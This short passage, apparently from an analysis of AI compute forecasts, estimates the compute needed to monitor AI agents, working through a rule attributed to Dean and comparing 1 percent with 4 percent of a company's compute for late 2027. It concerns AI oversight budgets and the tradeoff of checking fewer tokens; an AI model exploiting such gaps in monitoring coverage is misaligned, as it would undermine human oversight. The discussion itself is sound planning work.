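Overseeing agents also takes compute. Dean assumes that a monitor using a tenth as much compute per token checks half of the tokens that customers' models and AI researchers process. Monitoring therefore takes a twentieth of the compute used for that work and grows in proportion to it. For late 2027, this rule gives about 1 percent of the company's compute, or 150,000 H100-equivalents. Dean's table has 4 percent, which would match the rule if the monitors also checked experiments and synthetic data. A company that sets aside 1 percent but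 needs 4 percent would have to check fewer tokens, use a monitor that needs less compute, or take chips from other work.
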